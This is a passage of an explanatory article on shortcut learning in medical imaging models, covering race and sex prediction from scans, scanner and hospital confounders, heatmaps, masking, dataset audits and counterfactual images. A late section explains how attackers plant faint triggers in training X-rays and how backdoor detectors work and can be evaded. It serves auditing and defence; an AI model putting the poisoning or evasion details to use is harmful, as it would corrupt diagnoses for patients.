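The supplement to *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) gives the proportions in one large dataset. Anteroposterior views made up 75.9% of images of White patients, compared with 68.9% for Black patients, 72.1% for Asian patients and 66.1% for Hispanic patients. A classifier that knew only the view could distinguish Black from White patients with an AUROC of

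0.5 + (0.759 − 0.689)/2 ≈ 0.54.

The view is therefore a real but very weak cue. Exposure, contrast and processing could add to it, but nobody has shown that acquisition settings together account for an AUROC near 0.98.

The same study used a generative model to exaggerate the features that made a network more or less confident that a patient was Black, and a panel of experts described the changes. As the network's confidence rose, bones became more conspicuous and the collarbones sat lower relative to the tops of the lungs; as it fell, the upper lungs looked larger. Experts can see all three changes, although they do not normally read them as signs of race. The collarbones and upper lungs are near the top of the image, which fits the strong results from the top row of squares. But collarbone position depends on posture and the angle of the beam as well as on the body, and the panel warned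 that differences related to lung disease may reflect unequal diagnosis and living conditions.

The way scans are acquired clearly helps classifiers predict race, but how much acquisition contributes, and how much anatomy does, if at all, is unknown. *RadDiff* (2026), which uses language models to describe differences between sets of scans, attributes race prediction largely to non-biological confounders, but the evidence so far does not support a conclusion that strong.

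### Sex and age in the eye and the heart

In 2018, Ryan Poplin and colleagues trained a network to predict facts about patients from photographs of the retina, at the back of the eye. According to *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (2026), the network predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.97 and age with an average error of 3.26 years. It identified smokers less accurately, with an AUROC of 0.71.

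Later researchers looked for visible differences between male and female eyes. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes earlier work by the same researchers that predicted sex using only measurements such as the paths of the blood vessels, the shape and position of the optic disc, and the colour around it. In young adults, the AUROC was 0.78. Women's retinas had higher green and blue intensities and a more oval disc, and one of the main arteries ran closer to the fovea.

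These differences are visible but easy to overlook, because eye doctors have no reason to combine them to judge a patient's sex. They suggest that at least part of the signal is biological. Predictions based on these measurements score well below the network's 0.97, although the comparison is only approximate because the two groups of patients differed. According to the 2026 study, the features that networks use to predict sex remain elusive.

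Networks trained by different teams also seem to rely on different regions. The review *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* reports that the optic disc was important in work by Munk and colleagues, whereas the fovea was important to the network that Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) built in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*. Korot and colleagues trained their network on 175,825 photographs. It was 86.5% accurate on photographs from the same source but 78.6% accurate on photographs from elsewhere, so part of what it had learned did not apply to other sources.

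Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, predicted sex and age from retinal images of a varied group of hospital patients. The AUROC for sex was 0.80 with photographs and 0.90 with three-dimensional scans of the retina's layers. The average error in age was 6.3 years with photographs and 4.5 years with scans. The scans therefore contain information about sex and age that photographs lack or show less clearly.

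*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) reports that networks accurately predicted age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart, including at other institutions. They predicted race less accurately, and those predictions did not generalise well. The experiments suggest that the race predictions depended on other known differences between the racial groups in the data. This fits what doctors know about the heart, whose structure differs with age and sex, while standard ultrasound measurements hardly differ by race.

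### Does a diagnosis depend on race?

A network that can learn to predict race does not necessarily use race to detect disease. Banerjee and colleagues tried to connect the two in their preprint by training a network to detect disease in chest X-rays, freezing its parameters and replacing only its final layer with one trained to predict race. The AUROC was 0.80 to 0.86, depending on the racial group. They concluded that disease models are likely to learn cues related to race and "incorporate these cues in their decision making".

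Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, argue that this conclusion confuses encoding race with using it. A network *encodes* race if someone can recover it from the network's activations, and replacing the final layer tests only for this. The network *uses* race if its diagnosis depends on that information.

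Suppose a network represents each X-ray by two numbers, h₁ for signs of disease and h₂ for race. One version diagnoses disease from h₁ alone, while another uses h₁ + h₂/2, so race shifts its diagnosis. A new final layer can be trained to recover race from h₂ equally well in both versions, so this test can't show whether race affects the diagnosis.

Glocker and colleagues also showed that the test does not show whether a network learned anything about race from being trained to detect disease. They applied it to four networks, using chest X-rays from the public CheXpert dataset.

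| What the frozen network had learned | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, from patients of all three groups | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease, from White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random parameters) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

A network trained on everyday photographs, with no X-rays, did as well as the disease models at predicting race from X-rays. General-purpose image features evidently preserve enough information from an X-ray for a new layer to extract race, and even random calculations preserve some of that information.

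To test whether disease classifiers use information about race, Glocker and colleagues set a single decision threshold that gave a 20% false positive rate across all patients and compared the racial groups' error rates. They then resampled the test patients so that the groups had similar ages and disease rates, and compared again. In the CheXpert dataset, the differences disappeared for the label "no finding", which means that the X-ray shows no disease, so they probably came from the mix of test patients. For pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, Black patients still had lower rates of both true and false positives.

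Next, the team trained one network to predict disease, sex and race together. The diagnoses hardly changed, although this training might have improved them if race were useful for detecting disease.

The researchers also examined the main directions in which the activations varied between patients. In the network trained on all three tasks, patients differed by sex mostly along the first direction, by disease along the second, and by race along the third and fourth. These directions are perpendicular, so a diagnosis that depends mainly on the second need not depend on race. The researchers found no obvious racial pattern in the network trained only on disease, although its scores for pleural effusion were shifted for Black patients.

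Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the classifiers used race in their diagnoses, but they could not exclude a weak influence. The shifted scores could come from racial cues, or from differences in disease severity or label accuracy. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to change the link between an attribute and disease while keeping everything else as similar as possible. A study of medical scanners did this with equipment as the attribute.

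### Scanners that leave fingerprints

A photoacoustic scanner sends laser pulses into the body and records the sound waves that tissue emits as it absorbs the light. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) found that each of four scanners of the same model left its own acquisition signature. For instance, defective sensors caused streaks, unwanted noise produced faint rings, and laser energy varied between machines.

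The researchers then used calf images from 295 people, taken with two of the scanners. Of the 295, 153 had peripheral artery disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce the blood supply to the legs. Correcting the images for the known defects removed much of the visible difference between the scanners, but a network could still tell the scanners apart with an AUROC of 1.0. Given only a patch of 3 by 3 millimetres, it scored 0.98 with several wavelengths of light and 0.74 with one.

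To test whether networks use these signatures for diagnosis, Bender and colleagues selected training images to vary how strongly disease correlated with scanner. They measured the correlation with a coefficient φ, which runs from −1 to 1. If both scanners imaged the same number of people and half of all the people are ill, φ = −0.5 means that 75% of the people on one scanner are ill and 25% on the other.

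A network trained at φ = −0.5 performed well on test images with the same correlation or a stronger one. Its AUROC fell steadily as the correlation in the test images weakened and then reversed. The share of healthy people it correctly called healthy also differed by 50 percentage points between the scanners. When the training images had no correlation, performance stayed stable and did not differ significantly between the scanners. The correlation in the training data determined how the network treated each scanner, which is much more direct evidence that the network used information about the scanner than recovering the scanner from its activations.

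The bias was already present at a correlation of 0.25, which corresponds to illness rates of 62.5% and 37.5%. Networks probably relied on the scanner's signature because it was much easier to learn than disease, which they recognised with an AUROC of about 0.77.

Even the networks trained without a correlation encoded the scanner's identity, especially in their early layers, but this information did not seem to affect their diagnoses much.

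This cue comes from the equipment. Some of it is visible as streaks and rings in uncorrected images, but what remains after correction has been only partly identified. The two scanners used on patients were different versions of the same model, so some of the cue may come from the version rather than the individual machine.

### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

A classifier that uses a hospital's acquisition signature as a shortcut can appear to recognise disease. Suppose two hospitals contribute equal numbers of chest X-rays, and 30% of the patients at the first have pneumonia, compared with 2% at the second. A classifier that recognises only the hospital gives every patient from the first the same high score. It catches 94% of the pneumonia cases and wrongly flags 42% of the other patients, for an AUROC of 0.76. Its AUROC within either hospital would be 0.5, because every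 patient there gets the same score.

*AI pitfalls and what not to do*, a review of bias in medical AI, describes how John Zech and colleagues found that models predicted pneumonia by learning where an X-ray came from. It reports that models for COVID-19 also learned to recognise the institution instead of the disease. Alex DeGrave and colleagues showed in 2021 that COVID-19 models could rely on visible details, such as the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. A radiologist sees these markers in every image but has no reason to treat them as a sign of infection. The COVID-19 models learned these shortcuts because researchers had often taken the images of infected and uninfected people from different collections.

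The same problem affects microscope slides of tissue, because laboratories differ in how they cut, stain and scan their samples. In 2021, Frederick Howard and colleagues showed that networks could identify which institution had supplied a slide to The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection, even after standard corrections for colour. Patients' survival and genetic mutations also varied between institutions, so a network could appear to predict them from the tissue while partly detecting which institution supplied the slide. Some of these differences are visible as colour variations, but a pathologist would normally ignore them.

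Larger training sets have not removed the problem. Edwin de Jong and colleagues reported in 2025 that ten pathology foundation models, large networks trained on many slides for reuse in other tasks, all strongly encoded the medical centre that a slide came from. Biological information outweighed information about the centre in only one model, and only slightly. Glocker and colleagues distinguish encoding such information from using it to make predictions, and this result shows only encoding. A diagnosis based on such a model would still be at risk of error, especially if disease and medical centre were correlated in its training data.

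### Beer, beans and knee X-rays

Some predictions are so implausible that they almost certainly result from shortcuts. In 2024, Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether people avoided drinking beer or eating refried beans. The networks achieved an AUROC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans.

The researchers linked the predictions of bean and beer consumption to other information in the knee X-rays, such as the clinic and the patient's sex and race. If people at one clinic drink less beer than people at another, a network that recognises the clinic can predict beer drinking without detecting any effect of beer. The predictions reflected differences in equipment, sampling and patients' bodies. Processing the images beforehand did not remove these shortcuts.

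The AUROC of 0.73 for beer is close to the 0.71 for smoking in the retinal study. The smoking result is more credible because smoking could plausibly affect the blood vessels of the eye, but the score does not show whether the network detected an effect of smoking or some other difference between smokers and nonsmokers.

### Errors that fall on particular groups

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, found that chest X-ray models more often wrongly classified ill patients as healthy when the patients were female, younger, Black, Hispanic or insured through Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes. This error, called underdiagnosis, can leave patients without treatment.

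Such a difference can arise because a model is worse at telling ill from healthy people in one group, which would lower that group's AUROC. It can also arise when the model distinguishes them equally well in both groups but gives one group higher scores overall, so applying the same threshold to everyone produces different error rates.

Suppose the scores of healthy people in group A average 0 and those of ill people average 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. In group B, every score is 0.4 higher. The AUROC is 0.92 in both groups. With a shared threshold of 1, the model wrongly flags 16% of the healthy people in group A and 27% of those in group B. It misses 16% of the ill people in group A and 8% of those in group B.

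In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) built 117 chest X-ray classifiers by pairing each of nine public image encoders with each of 13 findings, then compared racial groups within each of two hospitals. No classifier showed a significant racial difference in AUROC. At one hospital, 107 of the 117 showed a significant difference in false positives, with a median of 12 extra per 100 X-rays without the finding. At the other, 54 did, with a median of 6.

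The study does not prove that the AUROCs are equal, because a real difference may not be statistically significant, particularly when a group is small. But the same pattern appeared with encoders trained on racially balanced data and even with an encoder whose parameters were random, so the unequal error rates can arise even when the encoder was not trained on unbalanced images. The comparison does not show why the scores shift or whether the classifiers use race.

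Changing the thresholds may remedy this without a new model. Lotter reduced a racial difference in underdiagnosis by choosing separate thresholds for the two X-ray views, which does not require knowing the patient's race, according to Lotfinia and colleagues. They recommend examining the threshold for each patient group before retraining a model.

Other evidence links unequal errors to models' encoding of race, sex and age. Yuzhe Yang, Haoran Zhang and colleagues trained models to detect fluid in the lungs, a collapsed lung or an enlarged heart. According to Lab Manager, a trade magazine, most of the models had different accuracy for men and women or for Black and White patients. The differences tended to be larger in models that predicted patients' demographic attributes more accurately. This correlation fits with the models using demographic information as a shortcut, but differences in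 disease or image quality between groups could also contribute.

Correcting a model's bias at one hospital may not protect patients at another. Lotfinia and colleagues note that models Yang's team had made fair on the original data were not consistently fair on new data. In MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, Zhang advises hospitals to train models on their own data whenever they have enough.

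Testing a model at a new hospital can reveal a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working there. A model that relied on recognising a particular scanner would do worse at a hospital without one. But if hospitals everywhere use the anteroposterior view for their sickest patients, a model that predicts illness from the view may perform well at all of them. The networks that predicted race from chest X-rays also kept an AUROC above 0.9 at every hospital system where Gichoya and colleagues tested them, although nobody could say what they were detecting.

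## How can a hidden cue be found in a model or its training data?

A diagnostic model can perform well at several hospitals while relying on a cue that nobody has identified. Researchers look for such cues with heatmaps, masking, additional classifiers, rearranged test sets and altered images. A heatmap suggests where in the image to look, but only a test that changes the cue, or its link to the label, can show that the model depends on the cue.

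### What a heatmap can show

Grad-CAM is a common way of making saliency maps, or heatmaps. It uses the last layers of a convolutional network, which represent the image as a stack of coarse grids called activation maps. Each grid records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position. Grad-CAM weights each grid by how much the class score would rise if the grid's values rose, adds the weighted grids and keeps the positive values.

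A heatmap shows where in an image the cue is, but not which property of that area mattered. A bright spot over the collarbone could mean that the network responds to the bone's density, its angle or sensor noise in that area. Heatmaps are even less helpful when a cue covers the whole image, as exposure and compression do. Radiologists found no region that consistently stood out in heatmaps for the networks that predicted race from chest X-rays.

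In many networks, the heatmap is also just another form of the class score. DenseNet-121, a network widely used for X-rays, averages each activation map Aₖ over its n positions p and adds up the averages with weights wₖ and a constant b:

s = b + Σₖ wₖ · (1/n) Σₚ Aₖ(p) = b + (1/n) Σₚ M(p), where M(p) = Σₖ wₖAₖ(p).

M is the heatmap before the negative values are dropped, and its average plus b equals the class score s. A strong heatmap is therefore not independent evidence of a high score.

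*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) tests whether heatmaps can warn doctors of mistakes. The researchers trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested them there, at Stanford Hospital and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Radiologists had outlined 827 findings in the Stanford images. For 520 of these, the study could also compare the heatmaps with points that radiologists had marked as most representative of the finding. The brightest point of the DenseNet's Grad-CAM map fell inside the outline for 57.5% of the 520, compared with 38.1% for the transformer's and 88.8% for the radiologists' points.

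Chapagai and colleagues then measured how strongly each heatmap concentrated on the chest. If a plausible heatmap indicates a sound decision, this measure should separate the model's true positives from its false positives. The table shows how well it did so for the DenseNet, as an AUROC, and gives the same figure for the model's confidence, defined as the distance between its score and the decision threshold.

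| Test site | Heatmap's concentration on the chest | Model's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Stanford | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Hanoi | 0.62 | 0.69 |

The heatmaps were uninformative at two sites and less useful than the model's confidence at the third. Combining heatmap concentration with confidence hardly improved error detection, and in Hanoi it made it worse. The combined rule treated concentration as a sign of error because, at NIH, calls with more concentrated heatmaps were slightly more likely to be wrong than other calls with the same confidence. In Hanoi, however, calls with more concentrated heatmaps were more likely to be correct.

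Checking whether a heatmap concentrates on the chest is a crude test of plausibility, since a shortcut inside the chest would also count as plausible. The heatmaps did reflect what the models had learned, because they changed almost completely when the researchers randomised the final layer. But a heatmap can reflect what a model has learned without showing whether the model's answer is right.

### Covering part of the image

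Masking can test whether a region of an image is sufficient or necessary for predicting the label. The region is *sufficient* if a network trained and tested on it alone predicts the label well. It may be *necessary* if an already trained network loses accuracy when the region is masked, although the blank patch itself may also have disturbed the network. Retraining on masked images shows what information the images contain, while testing a trained network on them shows what that particular network relies on.

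In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) used 93,203 chest X-rays from the PadChest dataset. They trained networks on full images, on the lungs alone and on everything except the lungs. They also made versions that kept or removed a rectangle around the lungs, because cutting along the exact outline leaves the shape of the lungs visible.

For all five diseases studied, the networks trained on full images did better on X-rays without lungs than on X-rays showing only lungs. When training and test images had the same masking, the AUROC for effusion, or fluid around the lungs, stayed between 0.85 and 0.93. For pneumonia, it was still 0.74 when both training and test images left out everything inside the rectangle. A simple classifier given only the patient's birth year, sex and X-ray view scored 0.72 for effusion and 0.60 for pneumonia, so those three facts don't fully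 explain the results.

Sourget and colleagues interpret this as a sign of shortcuts, but some medical evidence lies outside the lungs, such as an enlarged heart, which is one of the five diseases. Fluid around the lungs may also extend beyond the mask. The experiment shows that the networks did not need the lungs, but it does not show what they used instead.

The same test gave a more reassuring result for glaucoma, which doctors diagnose from the optic disc at the back of the eye. Networks trained and tested on photographs of the disc alone had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.68 for full photographs. The AUROC fell to 0.58 when the disc was removed, and to 0.44 when a rectangle around it was removed. These figures are rough because the dataset had only 1,345 images, but they suggest that the useful information is in the disc.

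Like masks, filters that remove a range of spatial frequencies test whether predictions depend on what was removed. Both can miss a cue that appears in several places, because the network can use the remaining copies. For example, blanking any one of nine squares barely affected the race predictions, even though several of the squares were informative by themselves.

### Can a classifier read the attribute from the image?

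When auditors suspect an attribute, such as the scanner, they can train another classifier to predict it. If a capable network cannot predict the attribute, the diagnostic model probably cannot use it either. If the network can predict it, the attribute is available, but the diagnosis may not depend on it. Glocker and colleagues compare one version of this test, in which the classifier predicts the attribute from the diagnostic model's activations, to a medical test that never misses a case but gives an unknown number of false alarms.

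A classifier can even appear to read an attribute that left no trace in the images. Consider again the two hospitals where 30% and 2% of patients have pneumonia. A network that recognised pneumonia perfectly, and nothing else, could predict the hospital with an AUROC of

0.5 + (0.30 − 0.02)/2 = 0.64.

In *Data AUDIT*, Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) assigned photographs of skin lesions a made-up attribute that was correlated with cancer, without changing the images. Networks trained to predict the attribute did well above chance when the correlation was strong enough, because they could recognise signs of cancer.

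Their method avoids the problem by scoring an attribute A on two properties. *Utility* is how much the attribute reveals about the label Y:

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a label with probabilities pᵢ, it equals −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, measured in bits. In the example, if the hospitals have the same number of patients, the uncertainty about pneumonia is 0.63 bits. Knowing the hospital reduces it to 0.51 bits on average, so the hospital's utility is 0.12 bits.

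*Detectability* is how well a network can read the attribute from the image once the label's contribution has been taken out:

CMI(Â; A | Y) = H(Â | Y) − H(Â | A, Y),

where Â is the network's prediction of the attribute. To compute it, the auditors usually divide the data into three parts, train on two and predict the third, and rotate until every image has a prediction from a network that did not train on it. They then compare the score with scores from shuffled attribute values, which show how large a value can arise by chance. For the made-up attribute, the detectability was indistinguishable from zero.

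### What G-AUDIT found in skin images

An attribute is a likely shortcut when it has high utility, high detectability and no medical reason to influence the diagnosis. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to text and tables under the name G-AUDIT. Its image example is ISIC 2019, a training set of 25,331 skin photographs, used here to distinguish malignant from benign lesions. The scores in the table are normalised, so they are not in bits.

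| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The three most suspicious attributes are unrelated to the patient, so an audit limited to age, sex and skin colour would have missed them. Image size and collection year probably indicate the camera or the clinic. The researchers had resized and cropped every image to the same dimensions before the audit, so the networks must have detected the original size from traces that remained.

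By contrast, networks could detect skin colour moderately well, but it was almost useless for predicting malignancy in this dataset. Using it as a shortcut would therefore do little to improve a model's predictions here, though the model could still be less accurate for some skin colours. Age has some utility for prediction, but it is also a real risk factor for skin cancer. Deciding which attributes are legitimate evidence requires medical judgement, because the scores don't measure legitimacy.

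Drenkow and colleagues also estimated how much a shortcut could reduce a model's performance. They added an artificial attribute to the images, varied its utility, and measured how far the model's AUROC fell under the worst conditions. At the utility of the most suspicious attributes, it fell by about 0.2. This is an approximate upper limit for a model that uses such a cue, and they did not find that any existing skin classifier loses that much.

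The earlier version of the method pointed to a similar risk in HAM10000, another collection of skin images. It ranked the source of the image as the most suspicious attribute, above the rulers that doctors sometimes place beside a lesion, which were already a known shortcut. Both audits can score only attributes that someone recorded. The earlier version also scores them one at a time, so it could miss many weak cues that are informative together.

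### Testing where the cue no longer predicts the label

A high G-AUDIT score suggests that a model might rely on an attribute. To find out whether a trained model does, researchers can test it on patients for whom the attribute no longer indicates the label. The simplest way is to divide the test set into strata, groups of patients with the same value of the attribute, and compute the accuracy within each.

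Suppose a pneumonia model has an AUROC of 0.70 within each of two hospitals, but scores everyone at the first hospital two standard deviations higher. Because 57% of the pairs of ill and healthy patients come from different hospitals, the overall AUROC is 0.84. The model is much less useful to a doctor at either hospital than the overall AUROC suggests.

In a 2026 paper in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*, a team led by Muhammad Dawood and Fayyaz Minhas applied this test to models that predict cancer biomarkers, such as mutations, from microscope slides. Doctors otherwise measure these biomarkers with laboratory tests. The study covered 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer, according to The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026).

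Biomarkers often occur together, so a model can predict one by recognising another. For instance, mutations in the gene BRAF often accompany microsatellite instability, a sign of faulty DNA repair. A model could learn to predict the mutations from the instability. The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* reports that accuracy fell substantially when models were tested only within groups such as high-grade breast cancers or tumours with microsatellite instability.

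The team also compared the models with tumour grade, which pathologists already assign by looking at the slide. For some biomarkers, the models' accuracy scores were just over 80%, compared with around 75% for grade alone. Much of what these models learned may therefore have been how to estimate grade. Unlike a scanner's signature, grade is visible and medically meaningful, but a model that relies on it can't replace a test for a particular mutation.

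A fall in performance within strata does not always mean that a model used a shortcut. If a mutation makes tumours more aggressive, grade is partly an effect of the mutation, and comparing only tumours of the same grade removes some real evidence. Small strata also give uncertain results. The study recommends combining stratified tests with permutation tests, which show the results that randomly shuffled data would produce.

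Researchers can resample the test set instead of splitting it, so that groups have the same disease rate, or they can test the model on images from another hospital. An external test breaks many links between cues and labels at once, including ones nobody thought of, but it also changes the patients and the quality of the labels. In the heatmap study, the DenseNet's average AUROC rose from 0.83 at NIH to 0.89 in Hanoi, probably because radiologists labelled the Hanoi images directly, whereas the NIH labels came from written reports.

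The same study shows why an external test should also check the decision threshold. At Stanford, the DenseNet was still fairly good at ranking patients with pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) above those without it, with an AUROC above 0.82. But with the threshold chosen at NIH, it detected only 0.8% of the oedema cases there, compared with 42.4% at NIH.

Swapping datasets can also suggest that differences in error rates have a cause outside the model. Glocker and colleagues trained disease models on two chest X-ray collections and tested each model on patients from the other collection. The differences in error rates between racial groups depended mostly on the test set, which suggests that they came from the mix of patients rather than from biases each model had learned.

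### Changing one attribute at a time

Most of the tests so far require a suspected attribute or region. An external test does not, but a fall in accuracy at a new hospital does not identify the cue behind it. Generated *counterfactuals* can suggest attributes that nobody had thought to record. A counterfactual is an altered copy of an image that shows what it would look like if one property were different. Oran Lang and colleagues at Google describe a way to make them in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*:

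1. Train a classifier, and continue only if it performs well, with a score of about 0.8 or higher.
2. Train a generator that turns each image into a list of numbers and rebuilds the image from them. The rebuilt image must look like the original and get the same response from the classifier.
3. Raise and lower each number separately, and record how much the classifier's output changes. Keep the numbers that change it by more than 0.15 in the largest share of images, and drop any that sometimes push it the other way.
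4. Show the altered images to a panel of doctors, social scientists and engineers, who describe each change and suggest why it might affect the prediction.

The team applied the method to eight tasks involving chest X-rays and photographs of the retina and the front of the eye. It recovered several signs that doctors know, such as the spoke-like streaks of a cataract and the widened retinal veins of smokers. Recovering these known signs confirms that the method can find real cues.

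Other attributes looked like shortcuts. Thicker eyeliner made the classifier more likely to predict low haemoglobin, presumably because women wear more eye makeup and more often have low haemoglobin. Exposure affected whether the classifier labelled a chest X-ray abnormal, although the paper's abstract and results section give opposite directions for the effect. The panel suspected that exposure indicated portable X-rays, which hospitals often use for sicker patients.

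One attribute made sense only to people who knew how the images had been collected. Both high blood sugar and a pale ring around the iris become more common with age, yet a thicker ring made the classifier *less* likely to predict high blood sugar. The photographs came from an eye-screening programme that refers its sickest diabetic patients elsewhere. The panel reasoned that the older patients who remain are healthier than usual.

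Paler eyelid edges raised the predicted risk of high blood sugar, and the panel thought this might reflect changes in the eyelid's oil glands. In Google's summary of the work, also titled *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, the panel's categories range from known associations to likely confounding. Neither the counterfactuals nor the panel can establish that an attribute causes or results from a disease.

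### When the generator misleads

A counterfactual can reveal only cues that the generator can reproduce, and a faint scanner signature may be too fine for it. Training the generator to preserve the classifier's output reduces this risk but does not remove it, because the generator could match that output by exaggerating another feature instead of reproducing the signature. The panel would then see the exaggerated feature but not the signature.

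Because the generator learns from the classifier's responses, it may also learn to add an invisible adversarial pattern that shifts the score. If a number in the list controls both eyeliner and such a pattern, the panel will see only the eyeliner and may attribute the whole shift to it. To check, auditors can measure the proposed attribute in real photographs, or make the same change by hand and see whether the classifier's output changes as predicted. Lang and colleagues also found changes that their experts could see but not describe or explain, so sometimes there is no named attribute to check.

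Their generator works best on standardised images and can perform poorly on ordinary clinical photographs of skin, where backgrounds, distances and camera angles vary. The University of Washington's *More than skin deep* (2024) nevertheless found a similar mixture of cues in its audit of melanoma classifiers. The classifiers relied on signs that dermatologists accept, such as darker pigmentation, but also on the pinkness of the surrounding skin.

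Making counterfactual images more realistic doesn't ensure that they are faithful to the classifier they are meant to explain. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* describes retinal counterfactuals, made with a diffusion model, that experts judged realistic. The method follows the gradients of robust classifiers. As earlier experiments showed, adversarial training makes a classifier's gradients look more like meaningful changes, but it also removes the classifier's reliance on many fragile patterns. If a hospital uses an ordinary classifier, the images may therefore leave out cues that the classifier uses but people can't see.

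### Cues planted on purpose

Researchers rarely know which cues a medical model uses, so they cannot easily tell whether an audit method has found the right one. They can test the method by planting a cue themselves and checking whether the method finds it. Attackers plant triggers in the same way, and in both cases training makes the model's predictions depend on a pattern with no medical meaning.

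Suppose an attacker adds the same faint pattern to a few hundred chest X-rays and labels them all "healthy", although many show disease. In the diseased images, the visible evidence contradicts the label, so the model can fit the label only by memorising each image or by giving weight to the shared pattern. Giving the pattern weight doesn't increase errors on the other images, because they don't contain it. The model can therefore learn to give the pattern more weight than visible signs of disease. Its accuracy on ordinary test images stays high, so testing on them doesn't reveal the pattern's effect.

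The pattern can be very faint because, as with adversarial perturbations, tiny changes add up over the whole image when the model's weights match them. Suppose a greyscale X-ray has 224 by 224 pixels, and its 50,176 values vary independently with a standard deviation of about 60 steps out of 255. The pattern raises or lowers each value by 2 steps, with the direction chosen at random. A sum that adds the raised values and subtracts the lowered ones then shifts by more than seven times its standard deviation.

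In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted three cues in training images: a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a slight blur of the background. To test whether a model had learned a cue, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes and measured how many switched to the cue's class. They classified a model as dependent on the cue if more than 85% switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every cue and class.

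The researchers then tested whether heatmaps and two other kinds of explanation revealed a model's dependence on a cue. When they knew the cue and looked at images containing it, they could find the tag and the stripes with heatmaps, but heatmaps were less effective for the blur. When they looked only at images without the cue, they could not reliably use the explanations to tell a dependent model from a normal one. Heatmaps also sometimes highlighted a cue that the model did not use.

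Explanation methods did no better in a study with people. About 200 participants, roughly half of whom had trained a machine learning model, judged whether a dog-breed classifier was ready for use. Without a warning about possible cues, none of the explanations helped them notice that a model relied on one. When participants were warned, only one method helped, and only for visible cues. That method measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user names in advance, so it cannot find a cue that nobody suspects.

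*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this conclusion, reporting that explanations contain significant information about whether a model depends on a cue, even if the cue is unknown. The two findings are compatible, because a statistical method may detect differences between explanations that people miss. But someone would still have to turn that information into a practical warning.

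### Searching for an unknown trigger

A trigger is easier to find when auditors know which images might contain it. Pavlak and colleagues added random noise of different strengths to skin images and trained networks to tell which images had it. Detection was perfect when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, but the AUROC fell to 0.71 at 0.01 and was close to chance at 0.001. In another experiment, their method detected 32 of 36 combinations of planted artefact and strength of correlation with the label. The four it missed all used very mild JPEG compression, which had almost no effect on the diagnostic models.

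These results are encouraging, but the detector was trained using a list of the altered images, which an attacker would not provide. Data-level methods therefore look for training images that differ from the rest of their class. One approach feeds all the images labelled "healthy" through the trained network and finds the direction in which their activations vary most. Images with a trigger may form a separate group along that direction, because the network responds to the trigger instead of the visible content.

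This method works when the trigger adds enough variance to stand out. If a share q of the images is shifted by Δ along one direction, the variance in that direction rises by q(1 − q)Δ². Suppose the ordinary variance is 1 and the shift is 10. A trigger in 5% of the images then raises the variance by 4.75, which makes the direction easy to spot. A trigger in 0.5% raises it by only about 0.5, which natural variation could hide. Harmless groups, such as X-rays from a portable machine, can also stand out this way, so someone has to inspect whatever the method finds.

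Model-level methods work without the training data. For each class c, a program searches for a pattern t and a mask m that send as many images as possible to that class, while keeping the mask small:

minimise the average of L(f((1 − m)·x + m·t), c) + λ·Σmᵢ.

The mask has a value between 0 and 1 at each pixel, which sets how much of the original image the pattern replaces. The weight λ sets how strongly the search favours small masks. If one class needs a much smaller mask than the others, that class may have a trigger.

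This search works better for small, conspicuous patches than for faint patterns that cover the whole image. Shifting a mid-grey image by 2 steps everywhere requires a mask value of about 2/128 at each of the 50,176 pixels. These values add up to 784, the same total as for an opaque 28-by-28-pixel square, so the trigger may not look unusually small.

The search can also raise false alarms. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found universal patterns that changed the predicted labels of most images in networks with no planted trigger, so a pattern that sends many images to one class does not prove an attack. Attackers who control the training can defeat the data-level check by penalising differences between the activations of clean images and those of images with the trigger.

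### An audit of a chest X-ray model

Suppose a company offers a hospital a pneumonia model with an AUROC of 0.88. The company trained and tested it on images from the two hospitals in the earlier example. An audit could proceed in this order:

1. List everything on record about each image, including the hospital, scanner, view, processing software and date. Then see how well these facts predict pneumonia without the image. The hospital alone gives an AUROC of 0.76, so 0.88 is less impressive than it seems.
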